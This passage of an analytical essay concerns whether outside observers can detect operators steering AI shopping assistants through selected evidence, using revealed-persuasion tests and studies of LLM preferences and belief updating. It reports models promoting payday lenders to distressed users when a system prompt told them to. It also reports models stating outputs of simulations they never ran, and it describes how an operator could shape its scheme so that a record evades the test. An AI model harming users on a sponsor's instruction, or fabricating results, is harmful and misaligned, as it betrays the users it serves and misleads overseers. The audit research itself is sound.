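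The documented systems mostly keep advertisements out of the answer. Qiu and Mei surveyed official statements as of May 2026:

- OpenAI says that advertisements appear below ChatGPT's answers, with labels, and do not influence them.
- Microsoft also puts advertisements below the answer in Copilot, with a sentence explaining their connection to the conversation.
- Google can show them above, below and, in some markets, within its AI Overviews.
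- Perplexity says that advertisers cannot pay to appear among its related products.
- Anthropic says that Claude will stay free of advertisements and that advertisers will not influence its answers.
- Meta uses conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements, and its official pages do not disclose any paid placement within the chat.

Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented product that runs an open auction to insert sponsored content into the text of an answer, though academic papers have proposed several designs for such auctions.

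In October OpenAI described how it selects advertisements for ChatGPT. A custom language model interprets the conversation, and the system then runs an auction and places the winning advertisement, as Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. This happens separately from writing the reply, so a delay in the advertising system doesn't delay the answer, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). On this account, the advertisement does not influence the answer. If so, Mensch's test would detect nothing in ChatGPT's recommendations, however much the advertisements sway users.

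These promises apply to the companies' own products. A shop or travel site that builds an assistant on the same models writes its own system prompt, within the model provider's rules. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reported that neither OpenAI nor Google then forbade using its models for personalised advertising. It demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that was prompted to slip relevant products into its answers and used retrieval to promote brands the model had never encountered.

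Maier and colleagues attribute the influence of a sponsor's suggestion to its place in the operator's system prompt, which models rank above the user's message. In their tests, the system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, and the user described financial distress. Both OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000.

A provider's policy for its own app is therefore a poor guide to how its model will behave for other operators. Anthropic keeps advertisers out of Claude's answers, yet Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the more expensive flight 28% of the time when a system prompt from a fictional travel company suggested it.

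## Is the assistant's utility known?

The same record can fail NIAS under the user's utility and pass it under the assistant's own, as happened when the system prompt added a bonus for S. Mensch assumes that the observer knows the assistant's utility. NBPS also depends on the assistant's utility, because that utility determines the corner beliefs.

### What a wrong threshold does to the test

In the shopping example, the only thing that matters about the assistant's utility is its threshold. Since R is worth 0, the threshold is

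loss from a bad recommendation of S / (gain from a good one + loss from a bad one),

or 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If a bad recommendation costs the assistant only two thirds of what a good one gains, its threshold is 0.4. If a bad one costs one and a half times as much, the threshold is 0.6.

Suppose the operator always wants S, knows the true threshold and uses the best scheme for that threshold. The observer assumes a threshold of 0.5 for both the assistant and the users.

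| True threshold | S recommended to users it fits | S recommended to other users | Revealed posterior after S | Value to the users | Observer's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30 of 30 | 45 of 70 | 0.4 | -7.5 | Fails NIAS |
| 0.5 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 70 | 0.5 | 0 | Passes every version |
| 0.6 | 30 of 30 | 20 of 70 | 0.6 | 5 | Passes the general test, fails the test for transparent motives |

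The operator has the same aim in every row and pursues it equally well. At a true threshold of 0.4, the assistant recommends S to 75% of users, and the observer concludes that no information could have led a rational assistant to do so, although information did. At 0.6, the observer wrongly rules out an operator that cares only about sales. This record is identical to the one for the milder slant, so the observer would attribute it to an operator that doesn't mind whether unsuitable users get S or R, although the real operator wants all of them to get S.

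A small error in the assumed threshold is enough to use up the 5 percentage points we allowed for noise in the test for transparent motives. This happens when the true threshold is just over 0.53.

The general version of NBPS is more robust on this menu. If the threshold is above the prior of 0.3, it rejects an informative record when a suitable user gets R. If the threshold is below 0.3, the assistant recommends S by default, and the condition rejects an informative record when an unsuitable user gets S. The observer therefore only needs to know which product the assistant recommends when it has no further information. With several menus, as in the tent example, the exact corner beliefs matter again.

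### Three views of a model's utility

Caplin and colleagues hold that the designer sets a model's utility. They call the loss function "a known and manipulable primitive", unlike a human's utility, which a researcher has to infer. In their pneumonia experiment, they chose the loss function themselves.

Even there, the loss function covers only part of the decision. It rewards confidence scores, and someone else decides which score is high enough to act on. With a weight of 0.99 on missed cases, a clinic that treated everyone with a score above 0.5 would treat some patients whose chance of pneumonia was barely above 1%, and the loss function alone does not justify treating them.

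Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy instead estimate the hidden utility from the network's decisions. Their method returns a set of utilities that explain the decisions equally well. For images in ten classes, each network has 100 unknown utility values and one unknown information cost, and the set narrows to a single utility only if the number of observed networks grows without limit. Jain and Krishnamurthy apply the same approach to language models and select two utilities from the set, the one that satisfies the conditions by the widest margin and the one with the fewest non-zero entries.

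An observer has to choose among the utilities in the set because some of them, such as a constant utility, are useless. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) excludes the constant utility by requiring the conditions to hold with a margin. Estimates can also reflect behaviour unrelated to preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates a model's preferences together with the noise in its decisions and its tendency to repeat its previous action. Without such a correction, an observer might mistake an assistant's habit of sticking with its first suggestion for a preference for that product.

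A more sceptical view is that the assistant may have no stable utility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* recommends using revealed-preference tests as diagnostics of a trained system, but does not accept a pass as evidence that a language model has a stable utility function of the kind that welfare economics requires. On this view, a record that fails NIAS is still informative about how the assistant behaves under one prompt and model version, but the observer can't use the fitted utility to infer the operator's aim.

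### Why an assistant is harder than a classifier

A classifier's loss assigns a number to each pair of prediction and true label, which is the form the theory needs. The network has one task and nobody gives it instructions.

An assistant's training is more mixed. In the standard method described in the survey, developers first train a model to predict text and then fine-tune it on example answers. They train a separate reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Finally, they train the assistant to score well with the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned version.

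The reward model scores an answer to a prompt. Unless the people comparing the answers know whether S fitted the user, their choices reflect how good the recommendation looked, and the reward has no separate value for each state. Developers also usually pool comparisons from many people. If some are more cautious than others, the score depends on who made the comparisons and how the training combined them, and it may not match anyone's threshold.

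Even a perfectly known reward would not settle what the assistant does. If λ is the weight on the penalty, the ideal result of the last stage is

probability of an answer ∝ its probability in the fine-tuned model × e^(reward/λ).

Suppose the reward for R is 0.5 higher than the reward for S, and λ is 0.5. If the fine-tuned model recommended each product half the time, the finished assistant recommends S about 27% of the time. If the fine-tuned model recommended S 80% of the time, perhaps because S is a famous brand, the finished assistant still recommends it about 60% of the time. An observer who knew only the reward could mistake this remaining tendency to recommend S for steering by the operator.

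Instructions make the assistant's utility even harder to know. Developers train assistants to follow them, so an operator can change the assistant's aim with a sentence. If we let the utility depend on the prompt, we could find a utility to explain any record. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, give a trivial example, which assigns 1 to whatever the model did in response to each input and 0 to everything else. They exclude it by requiring the utility to depend only on the action and the state. They also say that assuming a specific utility for a language model is "strong and hard to justify", partly because an experimenter can't credibly pay a model as one would pay a human participant.

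The designer's view is more convincing when somebody has trained a model for a particular trade-off. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, fine-tuned an open model towards preset attitudes to risk, and its choices matched the targets closely. An operator could do the same with a shopping assistant and would then have a good idea of its threshold. The outside observer would have to get that information from the company under investigation.

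### How consistent language models are

Language models often choose as if they had a utility function. In a 2023 experiment summarised in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods in decisions about risk, time, other people and food. They measured consistency with an index based on Afriat's theorem. The index is the fraction to which a shopper's budgets must be shrunk to remove all contradictions between choices, and equals 1 if there are none. The inconsistent buyer of coffee and tea would score 0.8, because the buyer spent $5 each time and passed over a basket that cost $4. GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in every domain and scored higher than human participants in comparable experiments. But the tests used few budgets, and Wen found in 2025 that giving a model a role such as "economist" substantially reduced its consistency.

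More recent models also produce orderly rankings. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the pairwise choices of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, so a utility that predicts a model's stated preferences may be a poor guide to what it does in a task.

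Mensch's test also requires more than the assistant's ranking of outcomes. The shopping assistant prefers a good recommendation of S to R, and R to a bad recommendation of S, whatever its threshold between 0 and 1. The threshold depends on how strong these two preferences are, and the evidence that their strength is stable is much weaker than the evidence that the ranking is.

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on menus of investments that differed in expected return and risk. The models nearly always rejected an investment that was worse in both respects, and their rankings contained almost no cycles. However, moving an option to another position could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a third option that was clearly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly the model preferred one of them to the other. Buchanan and Foster note that this instability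 affects choices only when the model is close to indifferent.

That helps little here, because an operator that sells as much S as possible keeps the assistant exactly at the point of indifference. Suppose being listed first adds 0.1 to the value the assistant attaches to a product. Its threshold for S is then 0.4 when S is listed first and 0.6 when R is. These are the two errors in the table above.

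A model's choices also depend on the task in which a question appears. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected over 1.2 million pairwise choices from five models. They asked the same questions on their own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. When the models compared countries, their choices differed significantly between two contexts in 37% of 300 tests. The share was 40% for subjective questions, such as which country has better "vibes", and 31% for objective ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five. Paraphrasing the question had far less effect, so an observer who checks only a few rewordings could easily overestimate how stable a model's choices are.

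In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues fitted utilities to choices between 50 outcomes. The broad order of the categories held when the context changed, but the exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one region equal one in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. If the shopping assistant's exchange rate between good and bad recommendations shifted that much, its threshold would move from 0.5 to 0.71 or 0.29. At 0.29, it would recommend S to everyone without any persuasion, because the prior of 0.3 is already above the threshold. Product recommendations may be more stable than trade-offs between lives, but an observer would have to show this for the particular assistant.

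Rewording a problem is sometimes enough to reverse a model's choice. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflicted, with 20 trials per model for each of two logically equivalent descriptions. The models chose a given option in 4.3% of trials under one description and 68.8% under the other.

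### Why the observer cannot simply solve for the utility

The linear program in Mensch's test already finds a utility for the operator, so one might hope that it could find the assistant's as well. It works because the corner beliefs are fixed numbers, and each inequality multiplies an unknown utility by a known probability. If the assistant's threshold t is unknown, the inequality for S at that corner becomes

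t × u(S, fits) + (1 - t) × u(S, does not fit) ≤ t × λ(fits) + (1 - t) × λ(does not fit),

where u is the operator's utility and λ gives the height of the line. Now t multiplies other unknowns, so the system is no longer linear and Farkas' lemma does not apply to it.

Mensch leaves open the case in which the observer knows the sender's utility but not the receiver's. If a revealed posterior lies at a corner of the region where an option is optimal, many different regions could have that corner, and they may share no other point. He calls finding the right conditions an "interesting and challenging open question". The problem is harder when the observer knows neither utility, as with most assistants.

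For S and R, we can avoid this problem by trying every threshold, but that quickly becomes impractical with larger menus. With five products and two states, the assistant's utility has seven free numbers, even after we remove the ones that never affect its choices. Trying 20 values for each would mean running 1.28 billion linear programs.

### Stating the utility in the prompt

An auditor who can't discover the assistant's utility could try to set it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) does this for factual questions with a scoring rule. A correct answer scores 1 - τ, a wrong answer scores -τ, and "IDK" scores 0. If the model has probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of p - τ, so its threshold for answering should be τ. When τ is 0.5, these scores are the same as the shopping assistant's utilities, with R in place of "IDK".

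If the assistant applied such a rule reliably, the auditor could learn more than it could from Mensch's test. The assistant would recommend S whenever its posterior was at least τ. The auditor could therefore vary τ to work out how often the assistant holds each belief, as long as the operator did not change its filter.

| What the assistant learned | S recommended at τ = 0.4 | At τ = 0.5 | At τ = 0.55 | At τ = 0.7 |
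|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the operator's best scheme for a threshold of 0.5 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Result of the compatibility check | 35 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Whether S fits, with certainty | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If τ rose slightly, an operator that pushes the assistant only just over its threshold would lose all its sales, while an honest operator with perfect information would lose none.

However, the models that researchers have examined most closely do not apply the scoring rule. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. An auditor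 who saw only the jump to 91% might have concluded that the models were following the rule.

Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. The larger Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold changed its abstention rate by only 3.4 points. An observer trying to measure an assistant's threshold by stating the odds that S fits could run into the same problem.

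Stronger models respond more. Moon cites work by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models a series of contracts in which they gained 1 for success and lost 1 for failure. The models' decisions to accept or decline were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported.

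The auditor should therefore check each model before relying on a stated rule. Moon's consistency check is easy to adapt. If the assistant recommends R to a user at one value of τ, it should not recommend S to that user at a higher value when it has seen the same material. In Moon's experiment, models failed a similar check on up to 40% of their questions.

Alternatively, a program outside the model could compare the assistant's stated probability with τ. This guarantees that recommendations of S never become more frequent as τ rises, but it replaces the decision rule that the audit was supposed to examine. A rule in the user's message may also conflict with the operator's system prompt.

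### Testing a range of thresholds

An observer who can't determine the threshold can report the result for every threshold that seems possible. The results for the menu {S, R} are as follows.

| Record | Thresholds that satisfy NIAS | Thresholds that pass the general test | Thresholds that pass the test for transparent motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's best scheme for 0.5 | Up to 0.5 | Above 0.3, up to 0.5 | 0.5 |
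| Milder slant | Up to 0.6 | Above 0.3, up to 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Perfect check | All | All | Only 0 and 1 |
| Perfect check with one suitable user missed | 0.014 or more | From 0.014 to just under 0.3 | 0.014 |
| Compatibility check | 0.14 to 0.6 | None | None |
| Overeager assistant | 0.15 to 0.41 | None | None |

The last two records fail the general test at every threshold, so an observer can reject them without knowing the assistant's utility. A single missed user is much weaker evidence, because it justifies rejection only if the threshold is at least 0.3.

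Not knowing the assistant's utility weakens the test for transparent motives most. If the observer may choose any threshold, every informative record in which all suitable users get S passes the test at some threshold. Even the perfect check could come from an operator that only wants to sell S, if the assistant recommends S only when it is certain that the user is suitable.

A second group of users restores some of the test's power. An operator that only wants sales keeps the revealed posterior after S at the assistant's threshold in every group where the share of users S suits is below that threshold. Suppose the posterior is 0.6 in a group where S suits 30 of 100 users. In a group where S suits 45 of 100, the posterior should again be 0.6, so the assistant should recommend S to 75 users. The observer can estimate the threshold from one group and test the prediction on the other if the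 stakes are the same for both groups and the prompt gives the assistant no reason to treat the groups differently.

### Using the user's utility instead

A regulator may not need to know the assistant's utility, because it can test NIAS with the user's utility instead. A failure then means that the assistant served users badly, whatever it was trying to do. The assistant that recommended S to 75 users served users badly even if it followed its own threshold of 0.4 perfectly.

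This seems the most defensible use of NIAS for a deployed assistant, but it tests whether the assistant serves the user and can't identify why it fails to. NBPS also loses its original meaning, because an operator persuades the actual assistant, whose corner beliefs may differ from those of an ideal adviser to the user.

The observer can at least investigate the user's utility, for example through prices, refunds and the cost of returning a product. But users differ. Suppose the operator uses its best scheme for a threshold of 0.5, but half of the users have a threshold of 0.4 and half have 0.6, with the same share of suitable users in each group. An assistant that serves each user well will recommend S after favourable material only to users with the 0.4 threshold. If the observer pools all users and assumes a threshold of 0.5, the record satisfies NIAS but fails NBPS, because 15 suitable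 users got R. Those 15 have the 0.6 threshold, so R was the right recommendation for them given what the assistant had seen.

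## Does the assistant form beliefs as the test assumes?

An observer who knows the assistant's utility exactly can still misread its recommendations, because the test also assumes that the assistant updates by Bayes' rule, starts from the observer's prior, and knows how the operator selects the material. If all three assumptions hold, the assistant's belief after favourable material equals the share of fits among the users for whom the operator shows it. Otherwise, the revealed posterior still equals that share, but the assistant's belief differs from it.

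Suppose an operator that only wants to sell S knows exactly how the assistant goes wrong. With the threshold still at 0.5, it can sell this much:

| How the assistant forms its belief | S recommended to users it fits | S recommended to other users | Revealed posterior after S | Observer's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the test assumes | 30 of 30 | 30 of 70 | 0.5 | Passes every version |
| Moves only two thirds of the way from the prior to the correct posterior | 30 of 30 | 20 of 70 | 0.6 | Passes the general test, fails the test for transparent motives |
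| Counts every piece of evidence twice | 30 of 30 | 45 of 70 | 0.4 | Fails NIAS |
| Starts from a prior of 0.25 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 70 | 0.57 | Passes the general test, fails the test for transparent motives |
| Takes favourable reviews at face value | 30 of 30 | 70 of 70 | 0.3 | Fails NIAS |

The assistant that underreacts to evidence leaves the same record as a perfect Bayesian with a threshold of 0.6, and the one that counts evidence twice leaves the same record as one with a threshold of 0.4. So with data from only one group of users, the observer can't tell whether they are wrong about the assistant's utility or about its beliefs.

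### Applying Bayes' rule

Language models that reason before answering can apply Bayes' rule almost exactly if the prompt contains all the numbers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein and asked models to work out a protein's class from up to six experiments. The prompt stated the prior and the probabilities of every result. Without reasoning, all five open models, including Qwen-2.5-32B and Gemma-4-31B, ended up assigning the right class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian would. With reasoning, the three models that supported it, all from 2026, came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma-4-31B did as well as the ideal Bayesian.

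A harder version had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on it until it could run Python code. It then wrote a simulation whose result came close to the right answer. When they couldn't run code, models sometimes reported the output of simulations they had never run.

Other experiments have found errors that better arithmetic may not remove. Under Bayes' rule, for example, the order in which evidence arrives doesn't affect the conclusion unless the order itself carries information. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, turned historical trials at London's Old Bailey into games in which a model plays the court and sees the evidence in three rounds. One version presented the most incriminating evidence first, and the other presented it last. After the first round, GPT-5, instructed to follow Bayes'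 rule, convicted in 87% of trials in the first version and 22% in the second.

By then the two courts have seen different evidence, so that gap isn't an error. After the third round they have seen the same evidence and should convict equally often. Cheng and colleagues report that all six of their models, which also included Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.1-8B, instead gave too much weight to early evidence. An operator could exploit this bias by putting the favourable reviews first.

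Reasoning can also entrench a first impression. A Bayesian can't predict the direction of its next update from its current belief, because it would already have made any change it could foresee. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested this property in six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4. A second model measured belief by rating how strongly the text favoured a claim at each reasoning step. In 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, a higher initial belief predicted a more positive change in belief.

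The average effect per step was about 0.04 for forecasting questions and 0.10 for contested opinions. With an effect of 0.10, the gap between a claim that starts at 0.8 and one that starts at 0.3 widens by 0.05 at every step. In forecasting, set-ups with larger effects tended to be less accurate. But He and colleagues studied how models respond to their own reasoning, whereas an operator controls the outside evidence.

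Some models change their beliefs even when they answer the same question repeatedly without new information. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with their earlier answers in view. Llama's probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. An auditor who repeats a question within one conversation could mistake this drift for the effect of the operator's material.

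Good beliefs don't guarantee good recommendations either. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games with hidden information, including a variant of poker. They trained simple classifiers to read the hidden facts from the models' internal activity. In four of five tasks, the classifiers identified these facts more accurately than the models did when asked. In the simplest games, the best response to the model's internal belief would have earned more than the model's actual play about 95% of the time.

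If a shopping assistant works this way, it can fail NIAS even after forming a sensible belief about S. Asking it how likely S is to fit wouldn't show whether it had formed one, because its answer may be less accurate than its internal belief. Sobotka and colleagues also found that the internal updates became less Bayesian as a game went on. In the simplest games, their correlation with the correct updates fell by more than half within ten rounds. A long shopping conversation could therefore produce worse beliefs than a short one.

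Most of these models are older or smaller than those companies deploy in late 2026. The gains from reasoning and code suggest that current leading models will rarely struggle with the calculation. Newer models may still make the other errors, since GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 both gave too much weight to early evidence or first impressions even though they reason before answering. Operators may also turn reasoning off to save time and money, so an observer needs to know the deployed assistant's settings as well as its model.

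### The assistant's prior

Mensch assumes that the sender, the receiver and the analyst share one prior, and even his version for varying priors requires the analyst to know each one. The observer can take 0.3 from the share of fits in the data, but the assistant has no access to that figure unless somebody puts it in the prompt. Its prior comes from training, and may reflect the brand's reputation, an older version of the product or a different mix of users.

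An assistant whose prior is too low is harder to persuade. If it starts with a prior of 0.25, the operator can show favourable material for only 23 unsuitable users before the assistant's belief falls below the threshold. An observer who assumes a prior of 0.3 will then find a revealed posterior of 0.57 and reject transparent motives, even though the operator wants only sales.

A prior that is too high can make an innocent operator look guilty. Suppose S is a famous brand and the assistant starts with a prior of 0.55. If the operator shows it nothing, the assistant recommends S to all 100 users, and the record fails NIAS. An operator that orders the assistant to recommend S would leave the same record.

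The assistant in this example makes no mistake in reasoning. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018), a theoretical study of choice over time, allows for agents like this, which are Bayesian within a wrong model of the world.

The assistant may not have one consistent prior. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers contradicted each other. For example, a model contradicts itself if it gives a film a 30% chance of a rating above 95 but a 20% chance of a rating above 90. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the scenarios contained a contradiction for almost every model and type of check. Within one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

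This inconsistency matters because the observer's data come from many separate conversations, and the assistant may start from 0.2 with some users and 0.4 with others. An auditor who can edit the prompt, unlike an observer who can only watch, could reduce the problem by stating that S fits 30% of users like this one. The reasoning models that Filbry and colleagues tested made good use of a stated prior.

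### Taking reviews at face value

The most doubtful assumption is that the assistant knows how the operator selects the material. Filbry and colleagues told their models how likely each result was under each hypothesis. Cheng and colleagues eventually showed the court all the evidence. Neither experiment tested whether a model discounts material selected by an interested party, as an assistant must when its operator earns a commission.

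Suppose the assistant applies Bayes' rule perfectly and has the right prior, but thinks that the operator passes on a typical review. It believes that such a review is favourable for 90% of the users whom S fits and 10% of the others. After a favourable review, its belief that S fits rises from 0.3 to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 = 0.79.

In fact the operator searches until it finds a favourable review, and shows the assistant one for every user. The assistant recommends S to all 100 users, but S fits 30 of them. The revealed posterior is 0.3, the users lose 20 in total, and the record fails NIAS.

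Successful steering of a trusting assistant therefore looks like poor judgement rather than persuasion. The operator changed only the information, and it got 40 more recommendations than it could have got from an assistant that knew its rule. Yet the observer must conclude that no information could have led a rational assistant to behave this way. That conclusion is correct if "rational" includes knowing the operator's rule, but it doesn't rule out steering by the operator.

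An operator can hide its influence by steering less than it could. If it shows favourable reviews for all 30 suitable users and only 30 unsuitable ones, the assistant's belief is still 0.79 each time, and the record passes every version of the test. The operator may stop there to avoid returns, or because it knows about the test. So a pass doesn't show that the assistant understood what the operator was doing.

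The assistant doesn't have to be completely naive for this to work. Suppose it gives probability w to the possibility that the operator shows a favourable review whatever the facts, and otherwise expects a typical one. It then expects a favourable review with probability 0.9 + 0.1w if S fits and 0.1 + 0.9w if it does not. Its belief after seeing one stays at or above 0.5 as long as

0.3 × (0.9 + 0.1w) ≥ 0.7 × (0.1 + 0.9w),

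which simplifies to w ≤ 1/3. An assistant that sees a 30% chance that its operator is always showing it good news will still recommend S to everybody.

An auditor could look for misplaced trust by telling the assistant the operator's rule for choosing reviews. If the assistant goes back to recommending R, it had been relying on a wrong idea of that rule. If it keeps recommending S, it may be following an instruction, or it may be unable to discount the reviews even when it knows it should. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, book buyers warned about sponsored titles seem to have had that difficulty.

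### Learning the operator's rule

A receiver who doesn't know the sender's rule at first might learn it from experience. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) studies a receiver who sees the true state after every round. For each signal, she counts how often each state has occurred and uses the proportions as her posterior. The sender uses the same rule throughout.

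The operator's best scheme does badly against this kind of learner. It makes the true share of fits among favourable cases exactly one half, so chance often pushes the observed share below that. After the assistant has counted 100 favourable cases, the observed share has only a 0.54 probability of being at least one half. The operator can then expect about 32 recommendations of S per 100 users instead of 60. More experience doesn't help, because the probability moves closer to one half.

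It is better for the operator to leave a margin. If it shows favourable material for only 20 unsuitable users, the true share of fits is 0.6. After 100 favourable cases, the observed share is at least one half with a probability of 0.98, and the operator gets about 49 recommendations. Probine and colleagues prove a general bound on how much the sender loses compared with its payoff from the same scheme when the receiver knows it. If the sender's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then after k rounds

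loss ≤ sum over signals of √(P(s) / k) × ν(s) / d(s).

Here P(s) is the probability of the signal, ν(s) measures how uncertain the state remains after the signal, and d(s) is the distance from the posterior to the nearest belief at which the receiver would change her action. For the favourable signal in the operator's best scheme, d(s) is 0, so the bound gives no guarantee. The bound is also loose in other cases. With the margin, it allows a loss of 24 recommendations per 100 users after 200 rounds, while the actual loss is about one.

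Probine and colleagues also designed schemes for receivers who learn. In one example, a city planner sends alerts about 20 possible incidents to people who want to visit the centre. When people know the scheme, the planner's payoff comes from four signals. When they have to learn it over 100 rounds, the planner does better with a scheme that relies on two signals and makes the best response to each more obvious.

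The operator that leaves a margin produces the same record as the milder slant, with a revealed posterior of 0.6 after S. The test for transparent motives rejects that record, even though the operator wants only sales and has adapted sensibly to an assistant that learns.

An operator that can change its scheme can do still better. Suppose it tells the truth about the first 200 users. The assistant counts 60 favourable cases, and S fits every one. The operator then shows favourable material for everybody. The proportion of counted cases that S fits falls slowly, and reaches one half only after another 150 users. By then the assistant has recommended S to 210 of 350 users, including all 105 whom S fits.

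Those are exactly the proportions under the operator's best scheme, so the combined record passes every version of the test. An observer who splits the data by date will find a perfect record followed by one that fails NIAS.

A deployed assistant can rarely learn in this way, because the conversation usually ends before anyone knows whether the product fits. If the customer returns it, the operator records the return, but the next conversation starts from the same model. The operator could pass the results on to the assistant, but an operator that slants its material has little reason to do so.

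Training on past cases can also teach the assistant how far to trust what it sees. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined versions of Gemma-2 9B that recommend one of three flights after seeing which flights the user preferred in earlier rounds. The original model agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about as often as random choice would. A version trained on users' true preferences agreed 69% of the time, and one trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations agreed 84% of the time.

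If an operator trained its assistant on real outcomes together with the material the assistant had seen, the assistant could learn that favourable reviews mean little. But the result for true preferences suggests this training may leave a sizeable gap, at least in small models. What the assistant learned would also be out of date as soon as the operator changed its filter.

### A test that allows for known errors

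If an observer knows how the assistant's beliefs go wrong, it can sometimes correct the test. Cheng and colleagues set out several formulas for common errors in human judgement. In one of them, *affine distortion*, the belief is a weighted average of the correct posterior and a fixed reference belief. The assistant that moves only two thirds of the way from its prior fits this formula:

belief = 1/3 × 0.3 + 2/3 × correct posterior.

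The assistant's belief reaches 0.5 when the correct posterior is 0.6, so the observer can replace the corner at 0.5 with one at 0.6 and run the test as before. The record of the operator that only wants sales now passes every version of the test. This also works with more states, because a weighted average keeps the edges of the regions straight and the observer still has a finite list of corners to check.

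Another formula, Grether's α-β model, raises the prior to the power α and the likelihood of the evidence to the power β before applying Bayes' rule. An α below 1 means the assistant neglects the prior, and a β above 1 means it overreacts to evidence. With two states, the observer again only has to move a corner. With three or more states, a β other than 1 generally makes the edges of the regions curved, and the short list of corners no longer covers every scheme the operator might prefer.

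Comparing groups with different shares of suitable users can help the observer tell such an error from an unusual utility. When the operator maximises sales and S fits 30 in 100 users, an assistant that overreacts, with a β of 2, and one with a lower threshold of 0.4 both recommend S to 75. If S fits only 20 in 100, the operator can get 60 recommendations from the first assistant but only 50 from the second.

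The observer would first have to measure the assistant's error, ideally by controlling the evidence in an experiment. Cheng and colleagues estimated α and β for Old Bailey judges from their verdicts in 446 court sessions. Stronger models matched the real verdicts more often when given these numbers than when given a description of the judge's character. The same approach might work for a shopping assistant, but the assistant's errors may not be stable.

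The operator can influence these errors through the system prompt. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-5 to apply affine distortion instead of Bayes' rule, its conviction rate after the first round in the prosecution's order fell from 87% to 26%. An operator could similarly tell its assistant to treat expert reviews as decisive, without changing the evidence or the assistant's aim. The observer therefore has to measure the error under the operator's prompt.

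None of these formulas covers the trusting assistant, because they all start from the correct posterior. The trusting assistant's belief after a favourable review is 0.79 whether the correct posterior is 0.3 or 0.5. A test that allowed the assistant to believe anything about the operator's rule would have no power, because for any recommendation of S or R, some belief would justify it.

*Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* requires agents to update correctly within their own model of how information reaches them, which keeps its theory refutable. A comparable rule might require an assistant to interpret the same kind of review the same way for every similar user. If it recommended S to one user and R to a similar user after equivalent reviews, and chance could not explain the difference, the observer could reject the hypothesis. But checking this requires a record of the reviews the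 assistant received, which the observer in Mensch's test doesn't have.

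## Can the data be collected from a deployed assistant?

The test needs a lot of data, even though it doesn't require a record of what the assistant read. Mensch acknowledges that it requires the true states, the priors, known preferences, and many decisions from the same menu by decision makers who share those preferences.

Records of human behaviour rarely contain all of this. A shop knows what its customers bought but usually not whether it suited them, and customers differ in what they want. Mensch's most promising case is a news website with a political slant, which decides which stories to cover, where to put them on the page and how to word the headlines. A researcher could track which links readers click, but would have to make assumptions about readers' priors and how similar their preferences are, or follow the same reader for a long time.

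The related test for rational inattention has been run on field data at least once. *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (2019) applied NIAS and NIAC to YouTube comments and found that groups of users were approximately rationally inattentive. But it constructed the users' utility from the data, while Mensch's test requires the observer to know the utility in advance.

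### What an assistant makes easier

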